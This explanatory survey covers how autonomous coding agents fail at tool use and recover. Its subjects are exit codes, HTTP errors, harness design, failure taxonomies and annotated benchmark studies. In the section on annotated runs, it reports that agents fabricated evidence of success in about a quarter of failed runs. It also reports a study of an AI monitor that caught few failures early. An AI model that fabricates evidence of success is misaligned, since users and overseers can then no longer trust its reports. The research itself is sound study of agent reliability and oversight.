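# Tool-use failures and recovery in autonomous coding agents

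## How a coding agent runs commands and reads the results

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and calls outside services until the task is complete or the run ends. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), a technical report on the open-source agent OpenDev, defines the harness as the layer that coordinates tool execution, context management and safety checks while the agent runs. Many writers call the harness a scaffold, but Bui uses that word for assembling the agent before the first prompt.

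A coding agent's actions go wrong in much the same ways as a human programmer's, such as when a service is down, a path has a typo, or an edit lands in the wrong place. A tool failure is a tool call that is malformed, returns an error, has the wrong effect, or returns a result that the agent misreads. Whether the agent recovers depends on what information the model receives afterwards and how it uses it.

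### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in how a project parses dates. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one takes. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of those tools. The call might specify a shell tool and the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, which runs the project's date tests.

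Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the format for tool calls by Claude models. Each call is a block with an `id`, the tool's `name` and an `input` object that holds the arguments. The response ends with the stop reason `tool_use`, which signals the harness to run the command. The harness then sends the output back in a new message, as a `tool_result` block with the same `id`. This message has the role `user`, which is also used for messages from the person.

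The model then receives the whole conversation again, with the result appended, and produces either another tool call or a plain reply. In most harnesses, a plain reply ends the turn, and a step limit ends runs that keep making tool calls. The full record of reasoning, calls and results is called the run's trajectory.

The loop runs the same way when a tool fails. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. They call the first request that contains a failed result the "decision step". At that step the model can repeat the call with the same or different arguments, call another tool, or answer in words.

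The harness can also change command output before the model reads it. OpenDev's tool layer, for example, blocks certain dangerous command patterns, shortens long output, applies timeouts and checks for stale reads, meaning edits based on an out-of-date copy of a file. These precautions are sensible, but shortening output can remove information the model needs. If a build log runs to thousands of lines and the harness keeps only the beginning and the end, it may drop the one line that explains the error.

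### Signals that something failed

A shell command on Linux or macOS ends with an exit code, a number from 0 to 255. Zero conventionally means success. The program's author decides what any other number means, and it doesn't always indicate a problem. The test runner pytest exits with 1 when it has run the tests and some failed, which may be what the agent wanted to find out. The search tool grep exits with 1 when it finds no matching line. The shell itself returns 127 when it cannot find the command.

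Commands also write text to two streams. By convention, results go to standard output and diagnostics go to standard error, but Git sends some ordinary progress messages to standard error, and many programs print their errors to standard output. A harness that forwards only one stream, or treats any text on standard error as a failure, will sometimes mislead the model.

Exit codes can hide failures too. If an agent runs `pytest | tail -n 20` to keep the output short, most shells by default return the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even when tests fail.

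Calls to web services come back with an HTTP status code, a three-digit number. MDN's *HTTP response status codes* groups these into five classes, of which the 400s mark errors on the caller's side and the 500s errors on the server's. Four of them matter most for agents:

- **429, Too Many Requests.** The caller has exceeded a rate limit. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, who defined the code, let the server add a `Retry-After` header with the time to wait; their example asks for 3,600 seconds.
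- **403, Forbidden.** The server understood the request and refuses it. The current standard, Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, advises clients not to repeat such a request automatically with the same credentials.
- **500, Internal Server Error.** The server hit an unexpected condition. The code gives no clue as to whether the condition will pass.
- **503, Service Unavailable.** The server is overloaded or under maintenance and will probably be back after some delay. It too can come with a `Retry-After` header.

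Servers don't have to follow this list strictly. An overloaded server may refuse the connection without returning a code. A server that limits request rates may drop connections instead of returning 429, and a server may return 404, "not found", instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource. A command's exit code also may not reflect the server's status code. For example, curl, a common command-line program for web requests, exits with 0 by default even when the server has returned a 503.

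A timeout means that no answer arrived within a set period, so the harness or the network library stopped waiting and returned a timeout message. The operation may never have started, may have stopped halfway, or may have finished just after the caller stopped waiting.

Above all these sits a flag that the harness or the tool can set. In Anthropic's format a tool result has an optional field, `is_error`, which the harness sets to true when the tool failed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, has an equivalent called `isError`. The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates two channels for errors:

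- A protocol error covers an unknown tool, a malformed request or a fault in the server. It travels as an error of the underlying messaging format, outside any tool result.
- A tool execution error covers a failed API call, an invalid argument or a broken business rule. It travels inside an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true. The specification's example is a travel booking with a departure date in the past, where the error text states the rule and gives today's date.

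The channel matters because it affects whether the model sees the error at all. Under the specification, the client (the harness's side of the connection) *should* pass execution errors on to the model and *may* pass on protocol errors, but the guide to the protocol's TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". This prompted a change to the standard. A design note, Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, proposed reporting invalid arguments as execution errors so that models could read the message and correct the call.

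Both flags are true-or-false values. They can mark a result as an error, but the model has to work out from the text what kind of error it is and what to do about it.

### Loud and quiet failures

A tool can fail without setting off any of the signals above. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools fail on purpose in four ways. Three caused what the paper calls loud failures, in which the agent got an explicit error: a timeout, a message that a tool was no longer available, or a rejected argument, as if a parameter's name had changed. The fourth caused a quiet failure, in which the call appeared to succeed and returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

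Quiet failures are easy to produce in everyday coding work. When the text editor sed is run to replace a phrase that does not occur in the file, it changes nothing and exits with 0. A test command pointed at the wrong folder may run a few unrelated tests that all pass. A failure is loud if an explicit error reaches the model anywhere in the result. The failure in the `pytest | tail` example is therefore loud as long as the last twenty lines include pytest's summary of what failed, even though the exit code does not show it.

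The distinction between loud and quiet failures describes only the signal the agent receives. A model can still overlook a loud failure, or catch a quiet one by checking the file after the edit.

### Four kinds of error and the right response to each

After an agent sees an error, it has to choose what to do. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors by the correct next action, a scheme they use in experiments on how to report errors to models. Their four kinds are below, with one example each. They call the third kind, permanent errors, "unrecoverable".

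| Kind | Example | Right next action | Repeating the call unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service returns HTTP 503 | Wait, then make the same call again if repeating it is safe | Will probably work |
| Fixable | An edit fails because its search text is empty | Call again with the search text filled in | Same error |
| Permanent | A service returns HTTP 403 because the request needs a token that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user, or take another permitted route | Same refusal |
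| Ambiguous | A file does not exist | Depends on why it is missing | Same error, unless something has created the file |

Coding agents often edit a file with a tool that searches for a given string and replaces it with another. If the search string is empty, the tool has nothing to look for and returns an error such as "old_string must not be empty". The agent can fix this with one corrected call because the message identifies the value that has to change.

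The 403 is permanent only from where the agent stands. HTTP's own rules allow a client to repeat a forbidden request with new credentials, and a user who supplies a token may clear the problem in seconds. The agent cannot produce that token by trying harder, so the useful thing it can do is say what is missing. (Even a valid token may not help, since Fielding notes that a server can forbid a request for reasons that have nothing to do with credentials.)

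A missing file is harder to handle because the same error message can have several causes. If the agent guessed the wrong path, it should list the folder to find the file. If the file comes from a build step that nobody has run yet, the agent should run that step. If the user described a file that never existed, the agent should report that instead of inventing one. Woo and colleagues put non-zero exit codes in the same category because, as with pytest and grep, the number alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong.

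None of three simple rules handles every error in the table. "Retry on error" works well for network faults in ordinary software, but here it handles only the 503. With the empty search string or the missing token, retrying uses up the run's limited steps and fills the conversation with copies of the same message. "Stop and report on error" handles the 403 caused by the missing token, but it abandons an edit that needed only one argument changed. "Change something and try again" fixes the edit, but after a 503 it makes the agent change a call that was already correct.

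Claude's documented behaviour varies with the error. When a tool returns a network error with HTTP 500, Anthropic expects Claude to apologise to the user and suggest trying again later. When a call lacks a required parameter, Anthropic says Claude retries two or three times with corrections before apologising. Suggesting that the user try later suits a chat about the weather, but an agent with hours of work ahead may well do better to wait a minute and call again.

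A harness can't determine from the status code alone whether an error is transient or permanent. A 429 with a thirty-second wait is transient, but one with an hour's wait is effectively permanent for a run that must finish in twenty minutes. A 500 might come from a temporary server fault or from a bug that the same request will trigger every time.

Retrying a call after a transient error can be unsafe if the call has a side effect, a lasting change such as a deleted file or a charged card, because the first attempt may have succeeded before the error came back. This risk disappears if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. HTTP defines PUT and DELETE requests as idempotent, but not POST requests, which many services use to create orders or payments. An idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request,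 can make retrying a POST safe.

### An error at one step and a failed run

An error occurs in a single step, while a failed run is one that ends with the task unsolved. Many runs contain errors without failing. For example, an agent might mistype a path, read the error message, list the folder and open the right file, which is a tool failure and a recovery within three calls. A run can also fail without any error messages if the agent submits a patch that fixes the wrong bug.

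The right response to a permanent error may be to stop, leaving the task undone. Woo and colleagues score agents accordingly on ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures. Under a permanent fault, a model passes if it stops when it should, even though the task is incomplete. A success rate that combines these passes with completed tasks is therefore higher than the share of tasks the model completed.

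Kraishan separates three abilities an agent needs after an error: noticing that something is wrong, changing course, and still reaching the goal. Most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached the goal, so an agent that never noticed the problem gets the same score as one that noticed it but couldn't find a way around it, although the two need different remedies. A good decision at one step also doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because a task with many steps offers many other chances to go wrong.

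Results also vary by chance. Kraishan ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, repeatedly on the same tasks with no injected fault. Two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A run that goes wrong after an error might therefore have gone wrong anyway, so researchers need to compare it with fault-free runs to tell how much of the damage the error caused.

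## The kinds of tool failure and whether they form a class of their own

Coding agents work mostly through a shell, a file editor and APIs for outside services, and how each of these fails depends on how it works. Researchers have classified these failures in several competing ways. They have not settled whether tool failures are a single kind of problem or several kinds that show up when an agent uses a tool.

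### Shell commands

Suppose six of a project's tests fail and the agent runs `pytest | tail -5`. Pytest exits with 1 and `tail` with 0. *Pipelines*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, states that a pipeline returns the status of its last command unless the `pipefail` option is on. The harness therefore records a success. The five lines of output include pytest's count of six failures but name only four of the failing tests.

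With `pipefail` on, Bash returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, which here is pytest's 1. But the option can also make Bash return an error when nothing is wrong. In `command | head -5`, for example, `head` stops after five lines, and the system may then kill the first command while it is still writing.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) recorded this mechanism in recent agents. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, fix bugs in pyflow, a Python framework for analysing code. The project's AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, gave `pytest tests/ifds` as a test command, but the maintainers had moved those tests in July 2026. Because the folder was missing, the command ran no tests and exited with an error. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated line, at least one such call ran no tests.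 Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors, because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet did receive the message that the folder was missing, but in 16 of its 38 runs on the old path, Haiku had sent standard error to `/dev/null`, which discards it. The agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs.

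Directory changes cause trouble because harnesses differ in what they keep between calls. If an agent runs `cd backend` and then `npm test` in a separate call, the tests may run in the wrong folder. Anthropic's *bash tool* describes a design in which the developer's application keeps one Bash process alive, so the directory and environment variables carry over. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command. According to Anthropic, a `cd` in Claude Code carries over only if the command ran in the foreground, exited with 0 and ended inside the project or another permitted folder. Environment variables do not carry over, and subagents, the helpers a main agent starts, lose every directory change. The harness in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) keeps neither the directory nor the variables, and its prompt includes a line to that effect.

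A `cd` can also go wrong inside a single command. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotates terminal runs by seven models from 2025. In one run, a GPT-5 agent searched for a Git repository, stored the folder name and ran `cd "$REPO_DIR"`. The command printed nothing, and the agent went on as if it were inside the repository. It built a website in the wrong folder before `git add -A` failed at step 23 with "not a git repository". The command can fail this way without an error because, if the search finds nothing, `dirname` turns the empty result into `.`, the current folder, and `cd .` succeeds without changing folders.

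Some commands never finish. `git commit` without a message opens a text editor, an installer waits for someone to type "y", and a development server runs until somebody stops it. The usual defence is a timeout, but this can fail too. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a bug report on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a command started a second process and then timed out. The harness killed the main process, but the second one kept running and held the output channels open. Codex kept waiting for the output to end, and the user saw only that it was "working".

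Some harnesses get no exit code for individual commands, even a plain `pytest`. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one that sends commands to tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background, and then reads the screen. The model has to judge from the text alone whether a command succeeded.

### File edits

In a search-and-replace edit, the search text has to match the file exactly, so a tab in place of four spaces makes the edit fail. Chen and colleagues cite a report on Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, in which the edit tool returned an error saying it had found 0 occurrences of the search text. The agent reread the file, sent an edit with the same problem and failed again, repeating this until it hit the iteration limit or the user closed the session.

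Search text that matches in several places is more dangerous if the tool accepts it. A line such as `return None` may occur ten times in a file, and a tool that changes the first match, or all of them, can edit the wrong function and still report success. Stricter tools return an error and require more surrounding text, so the agent can see that the edit failed.

An agent that edits from a stale copy of a file can overwrite other people's work. The agent reads the file, the user changes it, and the agent then writes a version based on what it read earlier. One Codex user reported this problem and proposed that the harness record each file's version and check that it hasn't changed before applying a patch. According to Chen and colleagues, an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

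Symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location, can cause an agent to edit files outside the project. Suppose the harness allows writes only under `/work/project`, and `/work/project/data` is a link to a shared folder elsewhere. A check that compares only the text of the path will approve `/work/project/data/config.yml`, and the write will go to the shared folder. The harness has to resolve the link before it checks the path. Even then, another process can change the link after the check but before the write.

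### Calls to outside services

A model can call a tool that does not exist, or a real tool with invented argument names. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected such errors in *ToolScan* from models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, including some small open models. Asked for horror films from 1970 to 2020, one model sent `releasestart` and `releaseend` to an interface whose parameters were `startyear` and `endyear`. Another sent the text "True" where the interface required a Boolean. GPT-3.5, asked for jokes about food, requested the category `workplace`. That call is well formed and returns jokes, so only comparing it with the request reveals the error.

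Newer models still make errors of this sort when the interface is unfamiliar. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 Flash Next on 55 desktop tasks, which involved clicking and typing, under two sets of tool definitions. The model's average score was 81.64 with the first set and 28.90 with the second. In one task, the second set required whole numbers for the click position, but the model supplied one-item lists (`[780]` and `[126]`) and failed before it could begin. With the first set, it finished the same task in 13 decisions.

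Sometimes the argument is fine and the harness corrupts it. In another report on Gemini CLI, the model wrote a commit message containing backticks. A shell treats text between backticks as a command to run, so that part of the message disappeared. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, a model left out the name of the coworker it wanted to question. The framework substituted Python's empty value, `None`, and ran the tool anyway. The resulting error, `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`, doesn't mention the missing name.

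When a service renames a field, calls that used to work break. If the service rejects unknown fields, the call returns an error. Many services ignore them, so a filter sent under its old name has no effect and the call returns unfiltered results.

An agent can mistake partial results for complete ones. GitHub's API, for example, sends long lists in pages of 30 items by default, and an agent that reads only the first page may report that a project has 30 open issues when it has 400. Fetching too much data can also cause a failure. A CrewAI user wanted a single record from a database, but the agent fetched ten thousand, and the next request exceeded the model's context limit and crashed the run.

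### How researchers have sorted them

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, built their scheme at Meta from hundreds of agent runs that developers had marked with "Dislike". It has three classes:

- **Specification drift.** The agent departs from the user's instructions or changes things nobody asked it to change.
- **Reasoning problems.** The agent gets stuck in a loop, for instance by making the same or a similar call three or more times in a row.
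- **Tool call failures.** The agent keeps sending invalid arguments or calling tools that do not exist without correcting itself, or it ignores a tool's failure and carries on.

The third class excludes errors that the agent fixes on the next call and outages that the agent didn't cause. The Gemini CLI edit that failed repeatedly could count as both a tool call failure and a reasoning problem. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they listed only the most common misbehaviours and that the scheme may not fit other companies' platforms.

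ToolScan classifies errors at the level of the single call into seven types: too few calls to satisfy the request, a wrong argument value, a wrong argument name, a wrong argument type, a repeated call, an invented function name and an invalid format. A program can detect five of these from the calls and the list of available tools alone. The other two, too few calls and wrong argument values, require a human-annotated answer to compare with. Too few calls was the most common error in the benchmark. ToolScan's 150 queries ran against services that always behaved the same way, so the scheme has no category for outages. It also doesn't cover shells or files.

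*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies 36 types of exception from a review of 55 studies. It labels each type by the part of the system where it arises (goal, memory, tool, interface and eight others) and by phase (reasoning and planning, execution, or both). The aim is to trace an error that surfaces during execution back to a mistake in planning. The scheme is particularly unclear about tool calls. Its table places the "tool invocation exception" in the execution phase, but the accompanying text traces such failures mostly to planning or to the call itself. The entries also overlap. The same example, an image tool that labels a tomato as an apple, is used for both a bad tool output and a malformed API response.

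Chen and colleagues read 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and the agent frameworks CrewAI and LangChain. They kept the 255 in which the bug depended on both a particular model response and how the harness handled it, and labeled each by what the model did and what the user saw. When a model sent unexpected tool arguments, what the user saw depended heavily on the harness. LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, because it usually passes the underlying Python error up without handling it. Gemini CLI returns the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 reports describe endless retries. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of 7.

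*When Agents Fail* (2026) reaches a similar view from six benchmarks, where the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the task. It recommends examining the model, the harness and their particular pairing before interpreting a failure.

These schemes also differ in how serious a problem must be to count as a tool failure. ToolScan counts a single bad call, while Wink counts a pattern of bad calls that the agent does not correct. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which sorts 1,100 unsuccessful coding-agent runs, has a class called "exchange breakdown" for tool exchanges and environment failures that the agent never recovered from and that prevented a valid repair. Their tool-failure rates therefore can't be compared with one another.

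### Are tool failures a distinct class?

The best argument for a separate class is that software can detect many of these failures without understanding the task. A harness can check a tool's name against a list, an argument's type against a definition, and the number of places where a search text matches. The bug reports support this. In 53 of the 62 reports of unexpected tool arguments, the user saw a crash, an error message, a loop or a hang. Where the model had ignored an instruction, 54 of 67 reports describe a result that was wrong without any visible error. (People report the bugs they notice, so quiet tool failures are probably more common than these figures suggest.)

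The remedies differ as well. Developers merged a change to the harness in response to 22 of the 62 reports about tool arguments and blamed the model in 5. For reports of ignored instructions, they merged a change in 11 cases and blamed the model in 22. The typical fix for a bad argument is to validate it before running the tool, as when Gemini CLI's developers made its file reader reject an undefined path. There is no comparable check for whether an agent did what the user meant.

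Separate research groups have also arrived at similar categories. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped more than sixty named error types from 27 papers into six clusters, one of which is tool invocation and parameter errors. They treat the agreement between unrelated annotation teams as evidence that the grouping is sound, but grant that others might draw the boundaries differently. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every call has a name, arguments and a format, and anyone who lists what can be wrong with a call will produce roughly the same list.

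In Wink, about 35% of the runs with tool call failures also showed another misbehaviour on Meta's list. The totals that Nanda and colleagues give imply a rate of about 18% for runs without tool call failures, so other listed misbehaviour was about twice as common where tool calls were failing. Long runs may account for part of this link, because they give every kind of problem more chances to occur. The other 65% or so of runs with tool call failures showed no other listed misbehaviour, compared with about 45% of runs with instruction-following problems. But the list is short and has no entry for an agent that acts on a wrong assumption about its environment, so a run in the 65% could still have gone wrong for that reason.

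The main argument against treating tool failures as a separate class is that wrong assumptions can cause them. Zhao and colleagues note that one observable error can have very different causes. In one of their cases, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had to create the folder `/srv/shared`. It ran `sudo mkdir`, which asks for administrator rights, and got the error `sudo: not found` because `sudo` was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which returned the same message. With `&&`, the shell runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so the message was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent gave up on `/srv` and built everything under its home folder, which was the wrong location for the task.

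The symptom is a missing command, which a harness could detect instantly. Installing `sudo` would have hidden the problem in this run without fixing its cause, a hasty reading of an error message. Zhao and colleagues class the failure as a false premise. Their nine causes of failed runs include knowledge gaps and blockers in the environment, but not tool failure. They trace most of the decisive errors to information that the agent had but misused.

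The same message can also call for opposite repairs. Imagine that a ticket system rejects a call with "unknown field: assignee":

- The tool's description may say `owner`, and the model wrote `assignee` from habit. The agent should reread the description.
- The service may have renamed the field last week, leaving the description out of date. Somebody has to update the description, because the model followed it correctly.
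- The service may be halfway through an upgrade, with one of its servers rejecting a field that the others accept. The agent should wait and try again.

Some taxonomies separate tool errors that the model causes from errors in the environment. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) does this, counting a wrong tool or a wrong parameter among the model's errors. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, makes the same distinction and warns that people misattribute both kinds. Developers look for a fault in the outside service when the model has invented a function, and they blame the model's reasoning when a service has changed its data format or hit a rate limit.

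In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents usually recovered from outdated instructions but never corrected them. Besides the pyflow test command, the experiment covered two other outdated instructions, and agents acted on an outdated path in 133 runs. They found the right place in 130 of these, usually within a few calls, and mentioned the mismatch in 21 final reports. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the experiment's 732 runs. They were not disobeying, because the task asked only for a bug fix. But the next session would meet the same obstacle, even though a count of tool failures would record 130 recoveries.

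On this evidence, tool failures form a class based on shared symptoms. A program can easily detect many of them, and some have a standard first response, so it makes sense for a harness to track them separately. But classifying something as a tool failure does little to explain why it happened or predict whether it will happen again.

### Which classification suits which purpose

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) follows a standard method for building taxonomies, in which the researcher first decides the scheme's purpose and who will use it. Much of the disagreement between the schemes here arises because their builders had different users in mind.

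| Purpose | Scheme | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a struggling agent while it is still running | Nanda and colleagues | Built on one company's runs; a run can fall into several classes |
| Compare how accurately models form calls | Kokane and colleagues | Leaves out shells, files and outages |
| Choose a handling routine for each type of exception | Zhou and colleagues | Overlapping types; the phase is often unclear |
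| Decide whether to change the harness or the model | Chen and colleagues | Covers only bugs that users reported and discussed |
| Find out why runs fail | Zhao and colleagues | Needs the whole run, and people to read it |
| Choose the agent's next action | Woo and colleagues | Some errors stay ambiguous until the agent investigates |

The schemes would treat the outdated pyflow command differently. Wink would probably give it no label, because the agent corrected itself within a few calls. ToolScan's nearest type is a wrong argument value, since the call was well formed and only the path was wrong. The closest match in SHIELDA is "outdated memory", information that was once valid and no longer is. Chen and colleagues would focus on the harness, which passed on a failed test command as a success. Zhao and colleagues assign root causes only to failed runs, so where the agent went on to fix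 the bug, they would probably record a recovery from an error without classifying its cause.

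## What annotated benchmark runs show

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached the goal, so somebody has to read the trajectory and label its steps to find out where a failed run went wrong. In July 2026 Zhao and colleagues published labels for 1,794 runs, covering more than 63,000 steps. Other groups have counted individual errors and how often agents corrected them. Most of this work is observational, so it can show what failed runs have in common but rarely what caused them to fail.

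### Reading 1,794 runs step by step

Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which each task has a written instruction, a container with a command line, and tests that check only the container's final state. They paired seven models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B) with three harnesses (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2). After dropping incomplete runs, they were left with 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed runs on 89 tasks. Pass rates ranged from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE to 45% for GPT-5 in OpenHands.

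Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence from each run. Two people then read every failed run independently and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But both annotators started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

For each failed run they marked up to three steps:

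- **Decisive error.** The mistake that determined the eventual failure. It need not be the first mistake in the run.
- **Lock-in.** The point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery.
- **First visible sign.** The first output that shows something has gone wrong, if there is one.

In the GPT-5 run that built a website in the wrong folder, the decisive error was the `cd` at step 2. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6, when the agent began setting up the site in that folder. They put the first visible sign of the error 17 steps later, at step 23, when `git add -A` failed.

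Recovery may still be possible after "lock-in". At step 23, the agent could presumably still have searched for the repository and copied its files there. Zhao and colleagues say they call an error unrecoverable only because they did not see the agent recover from it. A better model, or the same model on another try, might have recovered.

### Failures start early and show late

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, become locked into failure by about step 12, and shown a visible sign of it by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

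Agents had a median of one step to repair the mistake, although the median decisive error and the median lock-in were about five steps apart. The gap between two medians can differ from the median of the gaps. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 30 and lock-in at steps 3, 12 and 31, the medians are 7 and 12, five steps apart. The gaps within the runs are 1, 5 and 1, so the median gap is one step.

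About 39% of the decisive errors left no step for repair, 44% left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps. The delay before a visible sign appeared is harder to estimate, because the median of step 16 covers only the runs where one appeared.

### Most decisive errors were mistaken beliefs

Zhao and colleagues assigned one root cause to each decisive error. They call a cause epistemic if the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it.

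| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignoring evidence against an assumption | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the subject, tool or API | 24.0% |
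| | Sound plan, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Epistemic causes were the largest group in all 21 pairings of model and harness, though their share varied from 44% to 80%.

The 4.4% for misread output almost certainly understates how often agents make this mistake, because a misread message usually produces a false belief and the run may then be counted as a false premise. Zhao and colleagues use the Gemini 2.5 Pro run as their example of a false premise, even though the agent misread an error message when it took `sudo: not found` for a lack of permission. Its home folder was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator account, so it was probably already running as administrator and did not need `sudo`. It could have checked by running `whoami`.

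The environment's share may also be too low. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Excluding them makes sense for a study of agents' decisions, but it removes many cases in which the environment broke.

### What agents did after a mistake

Errors were common in successful runs too: 71% of those runs recovered from at least one.

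Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. However, 92% of successful runs (presumably of those that had a signal) acted on at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap comes from how it is measured. A failed run counts as reacting only if it does so before that point, and the first visible signal often came later. A successful run never reaches that point, so it has until the end to react.

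Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on a repair. The figures alone don't show that a cap would help, because a repair ends when it succeeds but can otherwise continue until the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

They also recorded what agents mostly did after lock-in:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
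|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Fabricates evidence of success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem took the most steps. This is harder to spot than a plain loop because each attempt can look reasonable on its own.

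Fabrication was more common than the last row suggests, because the table lists only each run's main behaviour. In 26% of failed runs, the agent made up evidence for a result at some point. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it usually followed the failure rather than causing it. For users, this means the agent's final message is least reliable in the runs that went wrong.

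### A monitor that missed most failures

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch a failure before the run ended. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor caught 18.2% of the openings that were past lock-in when it had only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. Its precision was 82%, and it raised false alarms on only 2–3% of early openings from successful runs. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, depending on the setting.

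The requirements helped most with errors that look fine unless you know the task. The share of neglected requirements caught rose from 3% to 22%, while the share of environment errors caught rose only from 38% to 42%, as these tend to show in the agent's behaviour anyway. A stronger model might catch more, but any system that corrects agents as they run will have the same difficulty, because a failing run may show few signs of error early on.

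### Do hindsight labels find the right step?

An annotator who knows how a run ended can easily find a mistake that seems to explain it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such judgements by restarting agents from points along their own failed runs and counting how often they then succeeded. The chance of success from a given point is what they call the prefix value:

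V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, B − t steps left)

Here hₜ is the history after t steps and B is the step limit, set at 100. If V is 0.6 before a step and 0.2 after it, the drop for that step is 0.4. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's normal pass rate for the task and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that pass rate. A step that improves the agent's chances counts as a negative drop.

Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent, Qwen3.6-27B in a small harness called mini-swe-agent. The agent was trying to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The researchers restarted the agent 15,576 times across those runs, then asked four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3) to mark the first mistake in each run.

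At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two GPT-6 models also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs that Shen and colleagues had mixed in. A human annotator flagged only 1 of those 10, but 5 of the 10 human labels that Shen and colleagues tested also fell on steps that did not lower the chance of success.

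These results are a good reason to trust the overall pattern in the Terminal-Bench labels more than the step number assigned to any one run. They don't refute the labels, because Zhao and colleagues asked for the decisive error instead of the first mistake, and people checked every answer.

The two studies agree fairly well on the overall pattern. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop at a median of 28% of the way through a run, and Zhao and colleagues found the decisive error at a median of step 7, in runs that typically took 27 steps. In 35 of the 47 restarted runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading code. Agents seem to lose many tasks by settling on the wrong explanation before they change anything.

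The restarts also suggest that many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no one step accounted for half of the loss. In simulations of such runs based on the measured curves, even the restart method picked the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The training data from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the source of the instructions for the four models, points the same way, with 6,257 incorrect steps across its 829 failed terminal runs, or about 7.5 per run.

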